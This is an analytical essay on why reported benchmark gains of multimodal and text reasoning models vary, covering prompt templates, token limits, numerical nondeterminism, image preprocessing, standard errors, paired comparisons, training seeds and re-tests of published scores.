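Developers usually train instruction-tuned models on conversations in a fixed format, called a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three prompts: the bare question, the question in the chat template, and the template with added math instructions. Instruction-tuned models did best with the third prompt and clearly worse with the bare question.

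Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math can score higher when given the question without a prompt template, so using the same template for both models in a comparison can lower the base model's score and inflate the gain.

Prompts for visual benchmarks vary as well. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) prompts the model to solve a "complex logical reasoning problem" step by step and box the answer. *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* gives the model MathVision questions without added instructions. For MathVista, it averages the scores from three prompts, one with only an instruction to answer in the required format. That average depends less on the wording of any one prompt, but it isn't directly comparable with a score from a single step-by-step prompt.

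### Token limits

If a model is still reasoning when it reaches the token limit, it usually hasn't stated an answer, and the evaluator marks the item wrong. The limit therefore affects two models equally only if they write answers of similar length. Suppose a base model writes short solutions and gets 50% of the items right. The trained model would get 60% right without a limit, but a quarter of its correct solutions are too long, so it scores 45%. The evaluation then shows a loss of 5 points instead of a gain of 10. A tight limit can also produce an apparent gain when training shortens a model's long answers without improving its reasoning.

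Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lowering the limit on response length reduced accuracy, by amounts that varied by model and test. They also found that long responses were more often wrong even when complete, and that responses close to a limit of 32,768 tokens were almost always wrong. Raising the limit would therefore correct only some of the answers that a lower limit cuts off.

In Gong and colleagues' multimodal experiments, extending the context to 16,384 tokens made little difference. GRPO's average rose from 40.8 to 41.4 and RAPO's from 43.0 to 43.8, leaving RAPO's lead almost unchanged. The two models share a base model and had similar training, so their answers are probably similar in length.

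The risk is greater when a comparison mixes models that answer briefly with "thinking" models, which write long reasoning. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* limited all 27 of its models, including several thinking models, to 4,096 tokens. It reports that longer reasoning can lower accuracy on perception tasks and calls this an overthinking penalty. Some of that penalty could come from answers that the limit cut off.

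A stop rule can cut an answer short, just as a low output limit can. Some evaluations end the output at a given string, such as a blank line. Stopping at a blank line suits one-line answers but cuts off a mathematical solution after its first paragraph. *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by applying a blank-line rule only where the benchmark defines one.

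### Rounding errors that change answers

Greedy decoding should give the same output every time, but it often doesn't because computers round numbers to limited precision. The common 16-bit format BF16 keeps only 7 bits after the leading digit, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078.

Because of rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In BF16, adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the order of addition depends on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size, the number of questions processed together.

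These errors matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. After that token, the two chains of thought diverge and can end in different answers. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) traces how such errors start in the hardware's arithmetic and build up through a model's layers until they change which token is most likely.

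In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues ran four text-only models with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They tested each configuration in BF16, FP16 (which keeps 10 fraction bits) and FP32 (23 fraction bits). The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points. The first two models listed are reasoning models.

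| Model | BF16, AIME 2024 | BF16, MATH-500 | FP16, AIME 2024 | FP16, MATH-500 | FP32, AIME 2024 | FP32, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

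The largest value, given in the abstract as "up to 9% variation in accuracy," is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations must be larger. On AIME 2024, 9 points amount to fewer than three problems. On MATH-500, which is closer in size to many visual benchmarks, the standard deviation in BF16 is about 1 point, which is still enough to matter if a paper claims a 2-point gain and ran the two models on different hardware.

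Reasoning models varied more on AIME 2024, probably because long outputs contain more near-ties. In BF16, over 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's MATH-500 responses differed between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling, with six configurations. For the same Qwen-based reasoning model in BF16, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 runs and 0.4 when they averaged 64. They attribute this variation largely to limited precision. But Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.3 points between single runs of this model. Averages of 16 such runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so ordinary sampling could explain nearly all of the 1.7 points.

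The simplest remedy is to compute in FP32, but this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each weight to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged. For evaluations that don't compute in FP32, they recommend sampling several times and reporting the average with error bars.

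Users of commercial models can't choose the number format or the hardware. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) tested several text-based reasoning strategies with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano and found that results varied between runs about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of vision-language models, points out that hosting services may also serve the same open model at several levels of precision. It therefore kept the provider and precision fixed throughout wherever it could.

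Yuan and colleagues caution that their results may not fully carry over to models that process images. The language part of a multimodal model does the same kind of arithmetic, so the effect probably occurs there too, though its size could differ. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that visual results varied with the versions of three software packages, but not by how much. Its results come from the versions that gave the best overall performance. This makes the results easier to repeat, but choosing software by score can also select a combination that scored well by chance.

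### Image size, order and preprocessing

Before a multimodal model processes an image, software resizes it and divides it into visual tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL, one visual token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a limit of 1,003,520 pixels allows 1,280 visual tokens. To fit a diagram of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels within this limit, the software would shrink each side by about 42%, reducing an angle label from 20 pixels high to less than 12. The model might then misread the angle, although its reasoning is unchanged.

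The software can also set a minimum size and enlarge images below it. *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* uses a range of 602,112 to 4,014,080 pixels for MathVision and 1,003,520 to 4,014,080 for MMMU. For MMMU, it also places all images before the text, following Qwen's public protocol. A toolkit that inserts each image where the question refers to it gives the model a different input. It is unclear how much the number of visual tokens or the placement of images changes scores on these benchmarks.

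The closest measurements come from *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which applied 133 alterations, such as blur, rotation and resampling, to the images in 532 MMMU-Pro questions and 869 questions from MMBench, a test of general visual understanding. The main results cover nine models that answered directly, without written reasoning. Resampling and elastic distortion lowered MMBench scores the most, by up to 34 points, whereas a strong reduction in brightness lowered scores by only 1.6 points on average.

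On MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning, the worst alteration lowered each model's score by 5.6 to 14.5 points. These drops are the worst of 133 results on a fairly small set, so they partly reflect chance. Averaged over all alterations, the change ranged from a gain of about 0.5 points for Qwen3-VL-4B to a loss of about 2.6 for Gemma-3-12B. Gemma leads Qwen 33.0 to 31.5 on the original images but trails by an average of about 1.6 points on the altered ones.

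Most of these alterations are harsher than the differences between two toolkits. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested changes closer to ordinary preprocessing. On SEEDBench, a multiple-choice test of visual understanding, shifting the image changed 6.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, padding or cropping changed 6.5% and rescaling changed 7.9%. But answers changed in both directions. Shifting turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so accuracy changed much less than the share of changed answers. Such image alterations mostly add noise to a comparison unless one model is more sensitive to them than the other.

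### Settings stated in five papers

The next table compares the settings of five multimodal papers, including *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), which tests prompts that repeat the input. A dash means the paper's main list of evaluation settings gives no value, though a supplement or the code may.

| Paper | Temperature | Top-p | Token limit | Runs | Image size | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
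| *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, baselines | 0.01 | 0.001 | 16,384 | 1 | – | vLLM, transformers and flash-attn, with versions |
| Zhang and Liao | 1.0 | – | – | 8 | – | – |
| *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* | 0.7 | 0.8 | 16,384 | 4 | pixel ranges for two tests, model defaults for the rest | LMMs-Eval |
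| *Seeing Isn't Enough* | 0.1 | – | 2,048 | 3 | – | – |
| *Replay Before You Reply*, Qwen2.5-VL | 0 (0.01 on LogicVista) | 1.0 on LogicVista, irrelevant elsewhere | 2,048 | – | – | vLLM |

Temperatures range from 0 to 1.0, and the highest token limit is eight times the lowest. Settings also vary widely in text-only papers. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the AIME 2024 settings for 21 text models, with temperatures from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and from 1 to 64 answers per problem.

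Image size is the setting most often missing from the multimodal papers, and none of the five lists appears to give the GPU type, batch size or number format used for evaluation. Less familiar settings can matter too. *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* uses a presence penalty of 1.5, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. A group that copied only its temperature and top-p would be running a different protocol.

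Settings can differ between the two sides of a comparison even within one paper. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* evaluates its baselines with nearly greedy decoding and one answer per question. For its own method, it samples 16 candidates at temperature 0.7, and a second model helps choose among them. The higher temperature is reasonable because the method needs varied candidates, but a gain over the baseline then combines the effects of the temperature and the second model. Running the baseline at 0.7 as well and averaging the scores of its answers would separate these effects.

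## How much scores vary by chance

Even if two models run with the same settings and the evaluator reads every answer correctly, part of the difference between their scores is chance. This chance has three sources:

- The benchmark contains one particular set of items. Another set of equally good problems would include a few more, or a few fewer, that the model happens to solve.
- The decoding seed fixes the sampling of answers. With another seed, the same model solves slightly different items.
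- The training seed fixes such things as the order of the training data and, in RLVR, the sampled answers from which the model learns. With another seed, the same recipe produces a slightly different model.

Scores can vary by chance with the decoding seed, the choice of benchmark items and the training run, and a paper can measure one of these sources of variation but miss the other two. For example, rerunning a finished model with new decoding seeds doesn't show how much its score would change with different items or a new training run.

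### The standard error of one score

If a model has a probability p of solving an item drawn at random, the variance of its mark (1 or 0) is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula by treating the test items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The table gives the results for four test sizes, in percentage points.

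| Items | Example | Accuracy 25% | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME 2024 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| 304 | small split of MathVision | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | MathVista testmini | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 3,040 | full MathVision | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

About 95% of the time, a score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy. A score of 70% on MathVista's 1,000 items therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 73%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

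The formula understates the standard error when items come in groups. MathVerse's 3,940 items are five versions each of 788 problems, and a model that can solve one version can often solve the others. At 45% accuracy, the standard error is 0.8 points if all items are independent and 1.8 points if the model always solves either all five versions of a problem or none. The actual error is somewhere between these limits. For DynaMath, which has ten variants of each of 501 problems, the limits are 0.7 and 2.2 points at 60% accuracy. Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34, on DROP, a text-only reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

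### Separating the items from the decoding seed

Suppose the model solves item i with probability p_i and answers each item k times. The variance of its avg@k score then has two parts:

variance = Var(p_i)/n + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(nk)

The first part exists because some items are harder for the model than others, and sampling more answers per item doesn't reduce it. The second part comes from sampling answers and shrinks as k grows. With one answer per item, the two parts add up to p(1 − p)/n.

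Hochlehnert and colleagues provide the numbers for a worked example. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a text-only model, averaged 28.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between ten runs. For a single run:

- The total standard error is √(0.287 × 0.713/30), or 8.3 points.
- The decoding part is the measured 4.8 points.
- The item part is √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points.

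Averaging ten runs reduces the variation due to decoding from 4.8 to 1.5 points. The total variation falls only from 8.3 to 6.9 points, because the variation due to the choice of test items stays at 6.7 however many runs are averaged.

A related mistake is to count the k answers to each item as separate items. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across 1,000 items, so that its average accuracy is 50%. The standard error is 1.6 points with one answer per item and 1.0 points with eight. Treating the eight answers per item as 8,000 independent items would give 0.6 points, which is much too small.

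Greedy decoding removes the variation from decoding but can increase the variation from items. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true/false questions with the same even spread of difficulty. At temperature 0, it is always right on the half of the items where it favors the correct answer and always wrong on the rest. The standard error on 1,000 items is 1.6 points, the same as with one sampled answer per item, even though repeated runs would give identical answers.

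#### When the choice of items matters

If two groups run the same model on the same items under the same protocol, only the decoding part can make their scores differ. The first section's base scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranged from 28.5% to 43.8% on about 3,940 MathVerse items. If these were the same items, the decoding part of each score was at most 0.8 points, so almost all of the 15-point spread must come from differences in protocol.

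The decoding part is also enough when the benchmark's own items are all that matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with published questions. But a paper that claims its model is better at visual reasoning is also making a claim about problems outside the benchmark, so its margin of error has to include the item part. Even then, the margin covers only other problems of the same kind, so a standard error from geometry diagrams can't show whether a gain carries over to maps.

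### What repeated runs show

The largest seed studies cover text-only models. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the decoding seed, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation on 30 items can't exceed 9.1 points if the answers are independent. In their main results, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 is about 3 to 7 points for most models.

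Each model was run three times on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Among models that share a starting model and score around 85%, the standard deviation across runs ranges from 0.1 to 1.9 points. The larger value is slightly above what sampling should produce with 500 problems, and the smaller is implausibly low. The range is this wide mostly because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

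*ReasonBENCH* compares text-based reasoning strategies and models using 30 runs per configuration. The score distributions overlap so much that comparing single runs can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model is truly 3 points better than another on a fixed test, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. Comparing single runs would put the worse model ahead about a third of the time, and comparing averages of ten runs would do so about 8% of the time. *ReasonBENCH* also reports that larger models within a family were more accurate and more stable.

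Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) found in *VANTAGE-Bench* that the spread between runs of a multimodal model can also be tiny. Their benchmark tests understanding of images and video, mostly from fixed cameras in places such as warehouses and roads. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times with greedy decoding and separately calculated bootstrap intervals over the items.

| Task | Scored items | Score | Standard deviation over three seeds | 95% interval from items |
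|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video questions | 1,195 | 66.4 | 0.09 | ±2.7 |
| Spatial pointing | 1,005 | 68.6 | 0.42 | ±2.9 |
| Event verification | 163 | 59.4 | 0.31 | ±7.6 |
| Video captioning | 104 | 29.6 | 0.32 | ±2.3 |
| Object tracking | 200 | 33.1 | 0.40 | ±2.9 |

Event verification has 163 items, so a 2-point difference between two models amounts to about three answers. Bhat and colleagues warn against treating such a difference as reliable on the basis of seed results alone, because seed runs keep the items fixed and so leave out the main source of uncertainty. For the video questions, the simple formula gives the same interval as their bootstrap, ±2.7 points.

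### Comparing two models on the same items

If two scores are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. With 1,000 items and both models near 70%, each score has a standard error of about 1.45 points, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.45, or about 2 points. But the scores of two models tested on the same items are not independent, especially if one model was trained from the other. Both models tend to solve the easy items and fail the hard ones, so much of the chance variation from the choice of items cancels out in the difference.

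A paired comparison uses this by looking at each item's change. The change d_i is +1 if only the trained model solves the item, −1 if only the base model does, and 0 otherwise. The gain is the average of d_i, and its standard error is

standard error of the gain = √(Var(d_i)/n)

Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, the trained model correctly answers 110 that the base model got wrong, and misses 80 that the base model got right. The net gain is 30 items, or 3.0 points. The variance of d_i is (110 + 80)/1,000 − 0.03² = 0.189, so the standard error is √(0.189/1,000), or 1.4 points. The table compares this with the standard error calculated without pairing.

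| Method | Gain | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores treated as independent | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 to 7.0 |
| Paired comparison | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 to 5.7 |

Only the paired comparison gives a confidence interval that excludes zero. If the two models' results had been unrelated, about 219 items would have changed from wrong to right and 189 from right to wrong. The gain would still have been 3.0 points, but the paired standard error would have risen to 2.0 points.

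A quick check for chance is to divide the net number of items gained by the square root of the number that changed in either direction. Here that gives 30/√190, or 2.2, and values above about 2 are unlikely to be chance. In the first section, plain GRPO gained a net 13 of Geometry3K's 601 items. That gain would pass the check only if no more than about 44 items, or 7% of the test, had changed. A table of accuracies alone doesn't show how many items changed.

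Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models on tests such as MATH-500 and sets of programming problems. On many tests, the standard error of the paired difference was about the same as that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n). For 1,000 items at 70% accuracy, this gives 1.4 points, as in the example. Readers can use this rule of thumb to judge published gains roughly without the item-level results.

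At about 35% accuracy on the 926 geometry problems of MathLens, the rule gives a standard error of 1.6 points, so a gain would have to reach about 3.1 points. The gains on the original diagrams, 2.9 points for VL-Rethinker and 2.0 for R1-ShareVL, are both smaller. The rule may be too strict for such closely related models, which often agree on more items than an average pair. But Chung and colleagues also found that the paired bootstrap intervals for some before-and-after changes in their study included zero.

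#### Why extra samples help more in a paired comparison

In the AIME example, ten answers per problem barely improved the precision of one model's score. They help more with the difference between two models. If the base model solves item i with probability b_i and the trained model with probability a_i, the variance of the gain is

variance = Var(a_i − b_i)/n + (E[a_i(1 − a_i)] + E[b_i(1 − b_i)])/(nk)

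Difficulty that both models share drops out of the item part of the standard error. Random sampling affects each model separately, so its effect remains in the decoding part. In Wang's comparisons, the decoding part is typically larger when each model answers once. On MATH-500, the item part was usually less than half the decoding part.

Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at 50% accuracy. With independent scores and one answer per problem, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant. Either pairing the two models' scores on each problem or averaging many answers per problem lowers this to about 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. A small benchmark can therefore detect a modest difference between similar models, but only with repeated answers and item-level results.

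### Training seeds

The calculations so far compare two finished models. A paper that proposes a training method usually makes the broader claim that the method itself produces better models. Testing that claim requires repeating the training, which is expensive. Two multimodal papers from November 2026 did this with three training seeds each.

Xiao and colleagues proposed VEP-RL, which adjusts training based on which parts of the image the model attended to in its correct and incorrect answers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with VEP-RL and with DAPO, using the same three seeds for both. The seed controlled the data order and the sampling of answers during training.

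In *LIFE-VLR*, Lin, Shu and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason through internal vectors instead of written text. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with an existing recipe, LVR, and with their own improved version of it. The statistical problem is the same for these models, although they are not multimodal reasoning models in the usual sense. The averages and the interval in the second row are calculated from the paper's results.

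| Comparison | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEP-RL over DAPO, 14 tests | 3.24 | 3.70 | 2.50 | 3.15 | 1.64 to 4.65 |
| LIFE-VLR over LVR, nine tests | 5.18 | 2.83 | 1.94 | 3.32 | −0.85 to 7.48 |

The interval for VEP-RL comes from a paired t-test. The three gains have a standard deviation of 0.61, so the standard error of their mean is 0.61/√3, or 0.35. With only three values, the standard deviation is very uncertain, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96. That gives a mean gain of 3.15 ± 1.5 points.

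This is good evidence that VEP-RL beats DAPO on this base model and this set of tests. The interval treats the 14 tests as fixed, so it leaves out variation from the choice of items. Including that variation would probably widen the interval only slightly, because there are so many tests. The interval also doesn't cover the paper's other two base models, where VEP-RL's leads of 2.44 and 1.93 points over the best rival rest on single training runs, or the experiments in which Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the method. Removing one step lowered the averages for the two groups of tests by 0.76 and 0.67 points. Since the overall gain has a seed spread of about 0.6, a single run can't show whether that step helps.

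LIFE-VLR has a slightly larger average gain, but its interval includes zero because the gains from its three seeds differ so much. The main results use seed 42, the most favorable of the three, which has the largest gain on seven of the nine tests. On CVBench, a test of spatial understanding and counting, the three gains were 12.2, 2.2 and 6.9 points.

The gain was larger with seed 42 mostly because the baseline, LVR, scored lower. LVR averaged 50.5% with this seed and 51.9% over all three, while the improved version averaged 55.7% and 55.2%. An unlucky baseline run can therefore inflate a gain even if the new method's score is typical. One of the three seeds had to give the largest gain, so this doesn't suggest that Lin and colleagues chose seed 42 for that reason.

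Other results in the paper make a real improvement more likely than the interval alone suggests. Lin and colleagues trained eight pairs of models, covering two larger base models and a second training recipe, and the average gain was positive in all eight. If each pair were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, all eight would show gains one time in 256. The evidence for a gain is fairly convincing, but its size on the 3B model could be anywhere from negligible to more than 7 points.

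Running three seeds can reveal that a result depended on one lucky run, as it partly did here. It can also establish a gain if the mean gain is more than about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the three gains, which is the threshold for significance. But three seeds give a poor estimate of the spread itself, because a standard deviation estimated from three values is compatible with a true one from half to six times as large. Three positive gains alone don't establish an improvement either, since they would occur one time in eight without any real effect.

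### Choosing the best result

All these calculations assume that the researchers decided what to compare before they saw the scores. If they pick the best of several results, the expected error is no longer zero.

Developers usually save several checkpoints, or copies of the model, during training. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent chance error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. With three checkpoints the excess is about 0.8 points, and with twenty about 1.9. If the base model has only one score, the whole excess becomes part of the reported gain. Checkpoints tested on the same items share most of the error due to the choice of items, so the independent errors come mainly from decoding and random fluctuations in training.

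Averaging scores over neighboring checkpoints can make a difference between models easier to detect. Wang reanalyzed two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software-repair tasks. With one answer per task, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors, which is too small to be significant. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. A plot of scores during training is less reliable than it looks, because every point uses the same items, and one curve can stay above another throughout because those items happen to suit that model.

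The same problem arises when researchers tune a method on the benchmarks they report. Lin and colleagues tried five weights for one part of their training objective, with one training run each, and the averages over the nine tests ranged from 55.1% to 56.4%. They clearly didn't choose by the average, since they kept a weight of 0.1, which averaged 55.7%, although 0.5 scored highest. Choosing 0.5 would have added 0.7 points to the reported gain, possibly by luck alone.

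They also credit this part of the objective with improving scores on two of the tests. On V*, a test of finding details in large images, accuracy was 73.3% with it and 71.2% with its weight set to zero. The gain amounts to four of 191 items, and the full method's score on this test had a standard deviation of 1.4 points between training seeds. On MMVP, another test of visual detail, accuracy was 2.3 points higher without it. Over all nine tests, the difference was only 0.3 points.

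Testing a method on more benchmarks also makes a chance gain more likely. If the method has no effect, each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement at the usual threshold. With 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one such result is 30%. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests.

Chance especially affects headline figures that give a paper's largest gain, because that gain often comes from a test with unstable scores. *LIFE-VLR* reports improvements of up to 17.35 points in its abstract. That figure comes from a single pair of training runs with a 27B model on CVBench, where the 3B model's gains varied by 10 points between seeds. The 27B baseline scored 66.6% on this test, 4 points below the 8B baseline, so its score may also have been low by chance.

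Publishing only significant improvements can inflate reported gains even if every research group tests only one method on one benchmark. Suppose many groups each test a method with a true gain of 1 point, and measure that gain with a standard error of 1.4 points. About one in nine would find a significant improvement and publish it, and the average published gain would be 3.4 points.

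## What remains of the gains when models are re-tested under one protocol

Several groups have re-tested released models using the same items, software and answer extraction for every model, and sampling several answers per item. This removes most differences in protocol and much of the random variation from sampling. It doesn't remove contamination, and it can't account for variation between training runs, because each released model comes from a single run.

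### Six mathematics tests for text models

The best-known re-test, by Hochlehnert and colleagues, covers text-only models. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500, Minerva (quantitative science questions) and OlympiadBench. Each model answered the AIME and AMC problems ten times and the others three times. They tuned the sampling settings for each model and used its proper prompt template. The limit was 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 for models built on Qwen2.5-Math.

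The table shows some of the results, with the standard deviation between runs. The last column gives the average gain over all six tests, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B** | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 71.5 ± 3.9 | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 52.4 ± 0.4 | |
| Open-RS3, RL | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 69.2 ± 5.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 | 51.8 ± 0.8 | −0.4 |
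| STILL-3, RL | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 72.5 ± 5.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 | 53.9 ± 1.5 | +1.9 |
| FastCuRL, RL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 78.8 ± 4.1 | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 56.5 ± 0.6 | +4.5 |
| DeepScaleR, RL | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 76.2 ± 4.6 | 87.8 ± 1.0 | 55.5 ± 1.1 | +4.6 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 56.2 ± 5.7 | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 29.0 ± 0.5 | |
| Oat-Zero, RL | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 66.2 ± 3.6 | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 43.8 ± 1.1 | +10.7 |
| Alibaba's Instruct version | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 67.0 ± 3.9 | 82.9 ± 0.1 | 41.3 ± 0.9 | +9.4 |
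| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 3.3 ± 3.3 | 30.0 ± 9.0 | 64.6 ± 1.0 | 30.1 ± 1.2 | |
| Open Reasoner Zero, RL | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 59.5 ± 4.5 | 83.9 ± 1.1 | 47.6 ± 1.7 | +17.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 52.8 ± 4.8 | 77.1 ± 1.2 | 38.7 ± 1.0 | |
| OpenThinker, SFT | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 71.4 ± 3.9 | 88.3 ± 1.4 | 55.6 ± 1.4 | +14.4 |

The models in bold are the starting points for the rows below them.

RL added least to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. DeepSeek had already trained this model with SFT on the reasoning of a much larger one, which lifted its average score on the six tests from 25.0 to 48.4. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement from RL in the three Open-RS models or STILL-3, and only modest improvements in FastCuRL and II-Thought. DeepScaleR was the only model they found to have robust gains on all the benchmarks.

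FastCuRL's average gain is almost the same as DeepScaleR's, so the two differ less in the numbers than in the paper's verdict. FastCuRL gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025, with a standard error of about 2.0 from decoding, and the paper regards this gain as not significant. DeepScaleR gained 8.0 points, but the test has only 30 problems, so the difference between the two gains is small, at about one problem.

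The table's scores are averages over several runs, but its spreads describe single runs. DeepScaleR's 8.3-point gain on AIME 2024 therefore has a standard error from decoding of only 2.6 points. The paper dismisses the gains in a figure caption because they fall within the range of the starting model's runs, but this test is too strict because it compares averages with individual runs.

RL on plain base models produced much larger gains, averaging 8 to 17 points for the 7B models. Hochlehnert and colleagues add that Alibaba's own instruction tuning did better than all of these RL models except Open Reasoner Zero. However, Oat-Zero averages 43.4, compared with 42.1 for the Instruct version, and falls behind when AIME 2024, which its starting model had partly memorized, is excluded. Open Reasoner Zero leads the Instruct version on five tests but trails on Minerva, although the paper describes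 it as ahead on all six.

The SFT models improved strongly on both old and new tests, but they had stronger models as teachers, so their gains don't show that SFT is a better algorithm than RL. OpenThinker2 beats its predecessor, OpenThinker, by 22.5 points on AIME 2024 but scores 4 to 9 points lower on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. Its developers did not report those three tests in their announcement, and Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that they had selected training data to suit the tests they did report.

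### Published and reproduced scores

Tu and colleagues compared text models' published scores with scores from their own tests, which averaged results over 32 answers per problem and used one answer checker and one family of prompts. The table shows all their comparisons.

| Model | Test | Published | Reproduced | Published minus reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 | +15.8 |
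| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 | +7.9 |
| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 66.5 | +6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 43.1 | 38.5 | +4.6 |
| Nemotron-1.5B v1 | AIME 2024 | 48.1 | 45.6 | +2.5 |
| AceReason-14B | AIME 2024 | 78.6 | 77.3 | +1.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 | −1.6 |
| AceReason-14B | AIME 2025 | 67.4 | 66.0 | +1.4 |
| Nemotron-1.5B v1 | AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 33.9 | −0.5 |
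| Nemotron-1.5B v1 | AMC 2023 | 79.3 | 85.7 | −6.4 |
| Polaris-7B | AMC 2023 | 89.0 | 93.6 | −4.6 |
| Nemotron-1.5B v1 | MATH | 91.9 | 92.0 | −0.1 |
| Nemotron-1.5B v1 | Minerva | 48.0 | 39.3 | +8.7 |
| Nemotron-1.5B v1 | OlympiadBench | 60.2 | 64.6 | −4.3 |

The reproduced score is higher than the published one in six of the fourteen comparisons. On average, the published scores are 5.2 points higher on AIME 2024 but 0.8 points lower on the other tests. AIME 2024 was the standard test for these models and has only 30 problems, so selecting good runs could explain part of this pattern. The sample is too small and too hand-picked to confirm this.

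Tu and colleagues warn that some sources reported one answer per problem and others an average over many, so the differences reflect changes in metric and sampling as well as everything else that changed. They therefore treat the table only as evidence that scores are sensitive to how models are evaluated. Re-testing reproduced three of the four published averages over 32 or 64 answers to within 1.6 points. Open-RS3's published 46.7%, by contrast, equals 14 of 30 problems, which is consistent with a single run. A lucky run alone is unlikely to explain the score, which is more than three standard deviations above the model's average in either re-test. Different settings or a choice among several checkpoints could also have raised it.

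The table also doesn't show gains directly, because it leaves out the starting models. A longer table in the paper's appendix includes them. Several models appear in both re-tests, and the next table compares their average gains over the six tests.

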